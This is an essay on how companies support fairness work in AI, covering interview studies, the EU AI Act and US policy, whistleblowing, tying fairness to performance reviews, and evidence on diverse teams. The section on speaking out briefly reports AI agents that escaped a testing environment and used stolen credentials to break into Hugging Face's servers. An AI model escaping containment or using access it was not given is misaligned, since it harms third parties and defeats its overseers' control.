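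All 16 interviewees mentioned the fear of bad press. Six said it helped to keep a list of other companies' public failures, and a few used the AI Incident Database, an online collection of such cases. A story about a competitor lets an employee warn managers about a risk without accusing anyone in the room. But the same fear can also lead companies to hide the work. One interviewee's company avoided making its responsible AI efforts visible because journalists might criticise them as inadequate.

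Customers were another source of pressure. An interviewee at a bank said that people would trust the bank less if it damaged its brand, and one at a small hiring-software firm said the firm would get no customers without the trust of underserved communities. But customers can only react to a harm they know about, and the 500 applicants in the lender example may never find out that the model was wrong about them.

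Nearly all the interviewees mentioned legal compliance, and one thought a company could be liable for billions. Even a weak lawsuit can worry a company, because the company may have to hand over internal documents before the trial. Some companies went further than the law required because they expected stricter rules. Deng and colleagues similarly found in their 2026 review that staff often cited regulation, including laws not yet in force, to win resources, and that this worked particularly well in companies that already had legal and compliance departments.

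The law can also hinder fairness testing by restricting the collection of sensitive data. One interviewee's company avoided this restriction by recording people's pronouns instead of their gender. Another interviewee saw a reason not to exceed current requirements, since future rules might conflict with what the company had built.

The interviews also support the claim that internal reforms last as long as they suit the company. Five people said that a good economy brought more resources for responsible AI work. Three described hiring freezes and heavier workloads in the downturn, when such work was more easily forgotten, though two of these three worked for a company in the responsible AI business. Wang and colleagues asked what had raised the priority of responsible AI, but did not check whether the products became fairer.

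### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to creating a legal duty to support people who check AI systems. It classes many systems used for decisions such as hiring and credit as high-risk. An organisation that uses one must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gave this job to an untrained volunteer with no power to overrule the software would break this rule. The company that makes the system must examine its data for possible bias and document the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

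These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. A lighter duty, to make sure staff understand AI well enough for their work, took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission later proposed loosening it.

The rule about competent, supported people covers only those who oversee a system in use. It does not guarantee a fairness specialist at the company that built the system any hours, budget or right to stop a launch.

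Federal policy in the United States has moved away from this kind of pressure. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1965 order that required federal contractors to take affirmative action, and told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes. In April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group, whether or not intent is proven. Much of the unfairness in AI systems takes this form. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality, in an order that treated diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts them.

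None of these orders repealed the civil rights statutes, so people can still sue employers for disparate impact, and states can enforce their own laws. But a December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An employee who used to win arguments by mentioning federal regulators now has a weaker case. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees had already seen companies worry in 2023 that doing responsible AI work might create legal risk. That worry is probably stronger now at companies that fear a federal complaint about diversity.

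### Acting together and speaking out

A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses a task. A respondent in the 2023 study by Widder and colleagues turned down a contract, saw the company hire somebody else, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. A large group of engineers who refuse together is much harder to replace, and no one in it has to be the only troublemaker. One interviewee thought that managers would give way if they risked losing a large part of their staff.

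A union could also bargain for rules that let workers safely refuse tasks. One respondent's company let anyone decline to work on software for military use. A similar rule might allow engineers to decline to release a model that failed a fairness test.

Few practitioners so far seem to see collective action as an option. No more than two of Widder and colleagues' participants raised unions, and one of them had tried to organise alone. None of the 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned collective action. American labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions more clearly than it protects those who protest about a product's effects on other people. It also excludes supervisors, which may rule out many heads of ethics teams.

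Whistleblower laws bar employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing. In the EU, this protection covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, which would not include a gap in loan approvals between groups. Such laws generally help only people reporting a breach or a serious danger, and many fairness problems are neither. Deng and colleagues cite two studies that recommend accessible ways for practitioners to raise concerns outside the company, but say it remains unclear how charities, journalists or other organisations could support those practitioners.

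A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such cases. Chan (2026) reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

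OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the three had done.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

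The public facts do not show who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but it could give the same reason to get rid of its critics. An independent reviewer with access to the policies and messages might settle the question. The three worked on safety, but fairness staff who deal with outside auditors could face the same uncertainty about what they may share, and they can lose their jobs if they misjudge it or their employer says they did.

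### The reply from research on privacy

Privacy went through a similar history earlier, and research on it suggests that outside pressure works best through people inside the company with real power. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered industry leaders. Some companies had built serious privacy programmes even though American privacy law looked weak and incomplete on paper.

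The officers gave much of the credit to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, and to state laws that made companies announce data breaches. The Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them all in advance. Because no checklist could guarantee that a company was safe, companies needed a senior person to judge what customers would accept and had good reason to listen to that person.

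Bamberger and Mulligan later compared the United States with Germany, France, Spain and the UK. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in more rule-bound countries such as France and Spain tended towards compliance processes and did less to build privacy into their everyday practices. Mulligan told an audience of privacy professionals that debates about the law had missed "the crucial role of the privacy professional" (IAPP, *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*).

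A precise rule on fairness could shrink in the same way. Suppose the law required lenders to compare approval rates for men and women and report any gap above 10 percentage points. A lender could run that test, find a gap of 9 and stop there, without looking at disabled applicants or at women over 60. Deng and colleagues warn of this in their review and point to the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on anti-discrimination law in the United States. Companies responded to vague mandates by building personnel procedures, which courts came to treat as evidence of good faith even when little else had changed. That example also counts against relying on vague laws, because the result was still box-ticking.

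The privacy comparison calls for caution for other reasons too. Bamberger and Mulligan studied leading privacy officers, who were likely to have better programmes than most. Waldman (2018) built on their work by studying the engineers and others who design products, and found that privacy barely figured in many of their decisions. A powerful privacy officer may therefore change much less than they believe. Engineers also seem to like clear rules, as the builders of recommender systems did when lawyers gave them a plain "no".

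The American model also needs a regulator that companies fear. A broad ban on unfairness gives a fairness officer plenty of influence if an agency may investigate next year, but very little if the agency has been ordered to focus on other matters. Companies in the United States still face private lawsuits and some state regulators, but a lawsuit is a weaker threat when it depends on a rejected applicant noticing the problem and hiring a lawyer.

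Lawmakers could get some of the benefits of both approaches by specifying who must have authority and leaving open how that person judges a particular system. The AI Act's rule on human oversight roughly does this. It is too early to tell whether companies will give the people they assign to oversight real power to overrule a system or only a title.

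## Does tying fairness to performance evaluation work?

Lawmakers can require a company to give somebody authority over an AI system, but the company will still review that person's performance every year. If the review ignores fairness, as practitioners in several studies complained, that person will get a better review by spending their time on other work.

Employers can tie fairness to performance reviews in two ways. They can credit effort, so that the hours an engineer spends testing for gaps between groups, teaching colleagues or checking another team's model count towards her rating. Or they can hold her or her manager to a measured result, such as a gap of no more than 2 percentage points between two groups' error rates by the end of the year.

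Suppose two engineers each spend 150 hours trying to improve speech recognition for people with strong regional accents. One succeeds. The other finds that the company has too few recordings and will not pay for more. Both get the same credit if their performance reviews are based on effort, but only the first is rewarded if the reviews are based on results.

### Credit for the hours

Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023 that companies include the time and effort spent on collaborative fairness work in their KPIs or OKRs. Fairness metrics would not capture most of this work, such as crash courses for new employees, because it does not change any model's error rate.

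A company can credit effort on fairness without getting less work done. Suppose engineers on a team each finish 20 features a year, and one of them spends 6 of her 40 weekly hours on fairness. She will finish about 17. If the review counts only features, she comes last on the team. If her manager lowers her target to 17 and records the fairness work too, she meets her target, and the company gets the same work from her.

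People can inflate their hours, or fill them with workshops that change nothing. A manager can guard against this by asking what the team tested and what it decided as a result, but then the manager has to judge the quality of the work, and such judgements have a poor record. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) cites studies in which supervisors gave higher scores to workers who shared their race, ethnicity or gender, and others in which managers interpreted scores loosely to pay their friends more. A Black woman who does much of her team's fairness work may therefore get less credit from a white male manager than a white man would for the same work. A written record and a second reviewer would probably help.

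Promotion panels also have to weigh fairness work against other work. If ten engineers are competing for two promotions, a paragraph about fairness in a performance review helps only if the panel values it as much as a product launch. Employees will presumably learn whether it does by watching who gets promoted.

Deng and colleagues, who proposed adapting KPIs to fairness, warned that doing so brings tensions and contradictions because it means trying to quantify something that nobody can observe directly. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by crediting hours and tasks instead of setting a target for fairness itself.

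### The case for results, and the shortage of measures

The main argument for judging staff by results is that a well-attended workshop does nothing for people unfairly refused a loan. Another is that a stated requirement can change what a team does when it is short of time. In interviews by Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 16 of the 26 practitioners left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against one another. Six treated it as negotiable and four as a core value. One participant expected a team to put fairness aside unless somebody made it an explicit product requirement. Another said there had been no trade-off to make, because nobody had asked for fairness.

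A results target has to be measurable, and most of these practitioners did not have a suitable metric. Three reported explicit fairness metrics, such as equalised odds. Eleven used ordinary performance metrics as a stand-in, and 12 reported limited or no evaluation of fairness. The sample is too small and varied to give rates for the industry, but it included senior people and spanned several continents.

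The stand-ins can be badly misleading. One participant, describing a Covid-19 dataset, said the model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Suppose a model is right about 85% of 900 patients from one group and 45% of 100 patients from another. It is right about 810 of the 1,000 patients (765 + 45), or 81%, so it passes the test despite being wrong about more than half of the smaller group.

Usable metrics exist, but companies lack agreement on which one to use. One of the three practitioners who used explicit metrics worked with Fairlearn, a Microsoft software package, to see how fairness traded off against accuracy. A participant who worked on a chatbot asked it the same questions about Christians and Muslims and compared the answers. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* (Işık and Goswami, 2025), based on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives,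 quotes an executive who knew how to audit financial statements but had no equivalent of accounting standards for fairness.

The choice of fairness metric matters because metrics can conflict. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant in the United States will reoffend. If its predictions of reoffending are right equally often for Black and white defendants, it cannot also have equal error rates for the two groups, because their recorded rates of reoffending differ. A manager whose bonus depends on one of these metrics has a reason to let the other get worse.

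Staff may also have little control over the fairness gap they are rated on. Ten of the 26 practitioners named the quality or representativeness of their data as a problem in checking fairness, and one said the company did not have enough data on women or on people of different races. An engineer whose rating depends on the gap would then be penalised for somebody else's decision about data. It would be fairer to apply the target to the manager who controls the data budget.

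### Meeting the target by making the system worse

Suppose a system makes errors for 6% of people in group A and 12% of people in group B, and the company sets a target gap of 2 points. The team can meet the target by cutting B's error rate to 8% or by raising A's to 10%. Raising A's rate helps nobody, and fairness researchers call it levelling down.

This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if an engineer trains 20 versions of a model and picks the one that passes without asking how it passed. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people from each group.

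| Version | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Gap | People wrongly treated | Every group at 9% or less? | No group worse than before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 12% | 6 points | 180 | No | – |
| Levelled down | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 220 | No | No |
| Mixed | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 160 | Yes | No |
| Improved | 6% | 8% | 2 points | 140 | Yes | Yes |

The last three versions have the same gap and would earn the same rating, although one harms 40 more people than the original and another harms 40 fewer. A ceiling on each group's error rate blocks the levelled-down version only if the company sets it low enough. A ceiling of 12%, which the original system already meets, would allow that version.

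A rule that no group may end up worse off than before also blocks levelling down. It rules out the mixed version too, which makes 10 more errors about group A and 30 fewer about group B. Whether that trade is acceptable is an ethical question, and a company could reasonably allow such small losses if someone senior approves them. The company could also judge the team on the error rate of the worst-served group instead of on the gap between groups. The team would then get no credit for levelling down, because that rate would still be 12%.

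A ceiling on errors needs to cover each kind separately. When the police forces raised their threshold for face searches, the gap in false matches closed partly because the searches returned far fewer matches of any kind. A target for false matches alone would have made the change look like a complete success.

Chance can also make the evaluation wrong. If the company tests the original system on only 200 people from each group, the measured gap will be 2 points or less in roughly one test in ten, and a team that has done nothing will meet its target. A team that has truly cut the gap to 2 points will miss the target about half the time. Testing 2,000 people from each group almost eliminates the undeserved passes, but preventing the undeserved failures requires some allowance for error, such as failing a team only when its measured gap is clearly above the target.

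Finally, the people under evaluation should not choose the test. A team that picks the recordings for a speech recognition test can raise group B's score by choosing clear ones. Işık and Goswami found that the teams that build models sometimes run the fairness assessments too. A bonus tied to the results would give those teams a motive to be lenient.

### When only part of the job is measurable

Economists have a general account of this kind of trouble. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employee who divides her effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. With two tasks, her pay is:

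pay = fixed wage + *a* × (measured output of task 1) + *b* × (measured output of task 2)

The employer chooses the bonus rates *a* and *b*, and the employee then chooses how to spend her effort. In the version of the model that applies most directly here, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. If an hour also raises either output by the same amount, she should spend all her time on the task with the higher rate, and she will do both only if the rates are equal.

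If nobody can measure task 2, the rate *b* is zero, and any bonus for task 1 leads her to put all her effort into task 1. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage, even with a perfectly good measure of task 1, as long as she is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus for one activity becomes less desirable as the activities competing for the same time become harder to measure.

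Their main illustration is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

The model gives a good idea of which way a bonus pushes people, even though real employees don't abandon every unmeasured task and many fairness advocates do unrewarded work out of conviction. If a company pays a team to narrow the error gap between men and women, the team will have less time to interview rejected applicants, test the product with disabled users or ask whether anyone should build it.

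The same reasoning explains why fairness work suffers under ordinary reviews, which reward launches. One practitioner told Işık and Goswami, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. A company that pays engineers £8,000 for launching on time could cut the bonus to £2,000 and put the rest into salaries. An engineer who delayed a launch to run a fairness test would then lose £2,000 instead of £8,000, and the company would not need a fairness metric. The company might also launch later, and it presumably pays the bonus to prevent that.

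Rules can replace bonuses when performance is hard to assess. A company could refuse to launch any product whose error rate for any group exceeds a set limit, without including error rates in anyone's performance review. Teams would still have some reason to game the test, but they would gain nothing by lowering error rates further at the expense of everything else. Many dedicated fairness teams want this power to block launches.

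Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with stronger incentives for the first. By this reasoning, a half-time fairness role is risky if the other half of the job carries a large launch bonus, which could draw effort away from fairness work. A separate specialist on a fixed salary would not face that incentive. However, the lenders who kept model building apart from bias testing suffered long delays and poor communication, which this simple model leaves out. A half-time role may still be the better choice if the company keeps the launch bonus small.

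### Rating managers on diversity

As far as the studies described here show, nobody has published a comparable test of fairness targets for AI teams, but American employers have long rated managers on a related goal, diversity. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined annual federal reports on the race and sex of each workplace's staff with a survey of when it had adopted diversity programmes.

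One programme was diversity evaluations, in which a manager's own review covers progress on diversity. Others assigned responsibility to particular people, such as a committee drawn from different departments or full-time diversity staff. The researchers estimated how the odds of a manager coming from each group changed after a workplace adopted each programme.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
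|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |

These are changes in odds, and the groups started from low levels. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were Black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. After diversity evaluations, the share of managers who were Black men fell from 2.4% to 2.2%.

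Evaluations worked better for white women in workplaces that had also assigned responsibility through a plan, committee or staff, but the combination brought no clear gain for Black women or Black men. Evaluations also did less harm at companies with federal contracts, which had to follow affirmative action rules. The odds for Black women fell by about 9% after evaluations at other employers, while the effect at contractors was close to zero.

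The researchers did not assign programmes at random, so workplaces that chose committees may have differed from those that chose evaluations. However, they compared each workplace with itself over time, allowed for changes in the local workforce and the law, and got similar results when they looked only at workplaces that eventually adopted a given programme. A more serious limit for this question is that the analysis recorded only whether a workplace had diversity evaluations, not whether they affected bonuses or whether anyone read them.

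Dobbin and colleagues later suggested that the results were poor because people tend to resist outside control of their work, so managers may have rebelled against the ratings. In their view, recruiting or training people from underrepresented groups won managers' support by giving them a part in the effort. The researchers could not observe the resistance directly. Kalev and Dobbin, in *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, followed more than 800 firms over three decades and again found that policies on paper often backfired. Mentoring, task forces and recruitment programmes led by managers did much better.

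This evidence favours making a named person responsible for fairness over adding fairness to every manager's scorecard. It only partly applies to AI. A workplace promotes few people in a year, and many things besides a manager's choices affect who is promoted. An engineer with the right data can change a model's error rates in weeks and check the result, so a results target may work better for software than it did for promotions. But engineers may resent outside control as much as managers do.

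### Microsoft's security reviews

Microsoft has already put a shared duty into everyone's review, though the duty was security rather than fairness. After a series of breaches, the company announced in May 2024 that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones (*Security above all else*, 2024). From 1 July, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024), security made up a third of the individual performance evaluation behind each senior leader's bonus.

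Microsoft then extended this to other staff. HR Grapevine's *Microsoft CPO tells staff* (2024) reported a memo from Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer, which made security a "Core Priority" for every employee. Those who could not show how they had prioritised it risked losing promotions and pay rises.

Microsoft used both kinds of evaluation. Ordinary employees had to discuss with their managers what they had done for security, which gives credit for effort. Executives had to meet milestones, which are closer to results, although meeting a milestone shows that the company carried out a plan, not that it stopped an attack. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reported that Microsoft would pay the executives' bonuses only after an independent third party had reviewed them, a safeguard that a fairness bonus would also need.

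The published results mostly cover staff activity. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that every employee now had the security priority in their review and that 50,000 had taken part in the company's security academy. Microsoft continued the wider programme and published another progress report, *Securing our future*, in July 2026. The training figures don't measure whether breaches became rarer. Even if breaches fell, it would be hard to attribute this to the reviews, because Microsoft changed its engineering and hiring at the same time and attackers also change their methods.

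Fairness would also be a harder case than security. A breach damages the company itself, whereas the lender in the earlier example bore only a small part of the harm its model caused. Microsoft's leaders therefore had a strong reason to take the security reviews seriously, and many companies would lack such a reason for fairness.

The memo also told staff to put "security above all else" when priorities conflicted, as Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo* reports. A rule like this makes a target effective, but it can come at the expense of other goals. In 2024 diversity and inclusion was also a priority in Microsoft's reviews, but an employee with time for only one of the two was expected to choose security. A fairness target that ranks below security and launch dates might have little effect.

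### Responsible AI in reviews

Işık and Goswami describe a Nordic energy company that added responsible AI to performance reviews for its AI and data teams, under a new category called "impact awareness". The company recognised data scientists who took part in fairness audits, made models more transparent or raised ethical trade-offs during development. Its vice-president of data said the change was meant to signal what the company valued and was "not about docking points".

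This approach gives credit almost entirely for effort. Because nobody can lose points in this category, it may carry little weight when colleagues compete for promotion. The article does not report any effect on the company's models, its staff's workload or who got promoted.

A European telecommunications firm described in the same article created an internal award for teams that made difficult ethical choices, such as shelving a promising model over fairness concerns. Such an award can recognise a decision not to launch, which would count as a failure in a review based on launches. But it goes to only a few teams a year, and an engineer who spends a few hours each week checking data is unlikely to win it.

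### An experiment inside one company

A company with many product teams could learn far more by testing both proposals at once. If it had 80 teams, it could randomly assign 20 to carry on as before, 20 to receive credit for fairness work in their reviews, 20 to work to a measured target that caps each group's error rate, and 20 to have both. The trial should last at least two annual reviews, since staff will not know whether the credit is real until they have seen the first round of ratings.

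Specialists outside the teams would measure each product before and after, using test data that the teams had never seen. The main outcome should be the error rate of the group each product serves worst, because levelling down cannot improve it. The specialists should also track something that no target covers, such as the gap between older and younger users if the target concerns men and women. If the targeted gap narrows in the teams with targets while the other widens, the multitask problem is real, and the company can see how large it is. The specialists would have to report any serious harm straight away, even if that spoiled part of the comparison.

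The company would need to record the effects on people as well as products. It could log who does the fairness work and for how many hours, then compare their ratings and answers to the four burnout questions used in the 2025 study of software developers. If credit works as its supporters hope, more people should share the work, and those who do most of it should no longer get lower ratings than their colleagues.

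Eighty teams would be enough to detect the larger effects. Half the teams would receive credit and half would not, with the same split for targets, so each comparison would be 40 teams against 40. If the change in error rates varied between teams with a standard deviation of 3 points, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting an average improvement of 2 points from either proposal. It could reliably detect whether credit and targets work better together than their separate effects suggest only if the extra improvement were about 4 points.

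Teams would talk to one another, and those without credit might resent it. The company could reduce both problems by assigning whole departments instead of individual teams, though the result would be less precise. It could also promise to extend whatever worked to everyone after two years. The effect on promotions would take longer to study. If one person on each of the 80 teams does most of the fairness work and a tenth of these people are promoted each year, there would be only about eight promotions a year to compare, so the company would have to follow careers for several years after the trial ended.

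## Does fairness work need people from the affected groups?

A company that credits fairness work, or sets targets for it, still has to decide who should do it. A common view is that AI teams need people from the groups that AI systems treat worse, because people who have experienced a harm notice it sooner and judge it better. Someone whose accent has caused problems with every voice assistant they have owned will probably think of testing accents before a colleague who has never had to repeat a command.

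People who argue for diverse staffing often combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that individual engineers from an affected group build fairer systems than their colleagues do. The second is that mixed teams catch more errors than uniform ones. The third is that affected people have a right to a say in a system, even if their involvement does not improve it.

### Standpoint theory

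The idea that disadvantage can be a source of knowledge comes from feminist philosophy and social science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins among the scholars who wanted research to start from women's lived experience, especially of caring work. *Standpoint Theory, in Science* (Wylie and Sismondo, 2015) describes the theory's central thesis as the claim that people whom others discount as sources of knowledge may understand social relations better than those who discount them.

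A wheelchair user, for example, soon learns which kerbs in a city have no ramp, while someone who walks can cross the same kerbs for years without noticing because they never need one.

On the usual account of standpoint theory, a person's social position makes some knowledge easier to gain, but they still have to work for it, often with others. A wheelchair user who has compared routes with 30 others, for example, knows more about a city's pavements than one who has only travelled to work. Critics often take the theory to mean that members of a group automatically know better. Alison Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* rejects this, along with the assumption that all members of a group share a fixed nature. Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade* that automatic knowledge could not explain why some members of oppressed groups sincerely believe the ideas that oppress them.

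So even standpoint theorists would not expect an engineer to write fairer code simply because she is a woman.

### Whether individuals from affected groups do better

The best test of that expectation is *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), in which about 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's scores on a maths test from biographical details in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. About four-fifths were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers had everyone's real test scores, so they could check all 8.2 million predictions. They also compared the predictions for applicants who were identical except for gender.

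The researchers randomly assigned engineers to four groups. One group got representative training data, and the other three got data from an unrepresentative sample of people, a common problem in practice. Of those three, one got no help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a plain guide to correcting the sample.

Poor data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only been reminded.

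This is strong evidence because the experiment measured what engineers produced rather than what they said. But only about 20 of the engineers (roughly 5%) were Black or Latino, so it could easily have missed a real difference for them. It is more informative about women, who made up 29%. The researchers had also chosen the problem, the data and the right answer in advance. Lived experience should matter most when a team makes those choices, and engineers in this experiment could not question whether a maths test should decide who gets a job.

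The result is also easy to misreport. VentureBeat's article on the experiment apparently first called white men the worst at reducing bias, and the publication had to correct the headline and text.

Group membership does affect how people judge harm, which is a different skill from writing an algorithm. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 people in the United States to rate how toxic 6,822 social media posts were to the group each post was about. Half the ratings of each post came from members of that group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often missed harm to Asian people, but for Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women they more often saw harm where members saw none. A team of well-meaning outsiders could therefore delete a lot of harmless conversation among the people it wanted to protect.

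However, an average difference between groups is a weak guide to any one person's judgement. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, made from prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe results. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The researchers call demographic attributes a crucial proxy for differences in viewpoint. That is fair for a pool of hundreds of raters, but a manager who assumed that a Black colleague would judge more strictly than a white one would be wrong roughly four times in ten.

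People also don't seem to be stricter only about pictures of their own group. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another analysis of how different groups rate AI-generated images, found consistent differences between groups that did not depend on whether an image showed the raters' own identity. This fits the idea that experiencing discrimination makes people more alert to harm in general. It gives much less reason to have women rate pictures of women and Muslims rate pictures of Muslims.

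### Whether mixed teams catch more errors

Cowgill and colleagues found no difference in how biased men's and women's algorithms were, but the algorithms made different mistakes. Two men's errors were more likely to resemble each other than a man's and a woman's were, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's.

The reason is statistical. Suppose two algorithms each have a typical error of 20 points on the test, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The typical error of their average is:

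20 × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

The typical error falls only to 19.0 points if *r* is 0.8, but to 17.3 if *r* is 0.5, because errors that are less alike cancel out more.

Averaging two algorithms does not cancel the errors they share. If both engineers used data that made men look better at maths than they are, both algorithms will overrate men, and so will the average. A mixed team can therefore make more accurate predictions without removing the bias in its data. The gain came from combining algorithms that engineers had written separately, so a team that writes one algorithm together may not get it.

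*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier stage of the work, when a team decides what to build. In the study, 54 software students worked in random pairs. Each pair scored 24 proposed features for a bank's loan-approval AI from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority). Eight features promoted fairness, such as considering other evidence about customers with little credit history. Eight threatened it, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods. The other eight were neutral.

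Afterwards the students filled in a private questionnaire about themselves. In 13 pairs at least one member was LGBTQ+, and in 14 both were heterosexual.

| Average per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ+ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Sum of the two, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Risky features scored 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
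| Fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The pairs with an LGBTQ+ member rejected about one more risky feature than the other pairs but gave top priority to fewer fair ones. Overall they were ahead by less than half a decision out of 16. By subtraction, both kinds of pair gave top priority to roughly one and a half risky features, so the main difference was that pairs with an LGBTQ+ member rejected more doubtful features outright, where the others hesitated. In a real project, hesitation might lead to a useful discussion or let the feature through.

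These numbers cannot support the paper's title. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. They also chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing the questionnaires, because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. Some students may not have wanted to disclose their orientation. Even if the difference is real, it could come from what LGBTQ+ students noticed individually rather than from working in mixed pairs. The experiment does provide a record of decisions people made, and a cheap design that a company could repeat with a few hundred professionals.

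Other evidence about teams consists of opinions. de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 people working on four AI projects at one software company in Brazil and Portugal. One project translated sign language, and an interviewee said that having a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked". Another said it had led the team to reconsider its interaction design. One team revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, and other visible skin conditions that standard models had failed to represent.

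These are plausible examples of someone noticing what others had missed. But the researchers did not compare the resulting products with those of less diverse teams, and 20 of the 25 interviewees were white. No interviewee described a drawback of diversity, although earlier research on software teams has found communication problems and conflict. The researchers suggest that interviewees may have given socially acceptable answers because they were not anonymous.

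In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025) surveyed 61 AI practitioners, most of them developers, in late 2024. Of these, 67% thought that diverse teams reduce bias in AI systems, and 10% thought such teams had little or no effect. A company could infer that most colleagues would probably welcome a diverse team, but the survey doesn't show whether diverse teams reduce bias.

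### A right to a say

The argument that affected people have a right to a say does not depend on any of these results. People whose custody photographs are in the police database bear the risk of a wrong match, and they would have a reasonable claim to be heard even if outsiders could measure that risk perfectly.

Hiring people from the group does little to satisfy this right, because employees answer to their employer and no one in the group chose them as representatives. Asking the general public may not satisfy it either, because a small group can easily be outvoted.

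Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, show how this can happen. They had AI agents play people of different races, genders and political views, and recorded everyday choices on which the groups differed. They then asked 500 American adults to compare 306 of these cases in pairs and choose which case in each pair more deserved a review. One case, in which all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th. Participants gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, and some found it believable that non-binary people would avoid others.

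The researchers did not check whether non-binary participants ranked these cases differently, and group members can accept stereotypes too. For example, one participant explained a result by saying "us Conservatives are patient". Still, Alexander and colleagues sensibly advise auditors to include the communities concerned and to keep a record of dissent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar argument on the grounds that a majority vote can erase the views of those most exposed to a harm.

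### One person and a whole group

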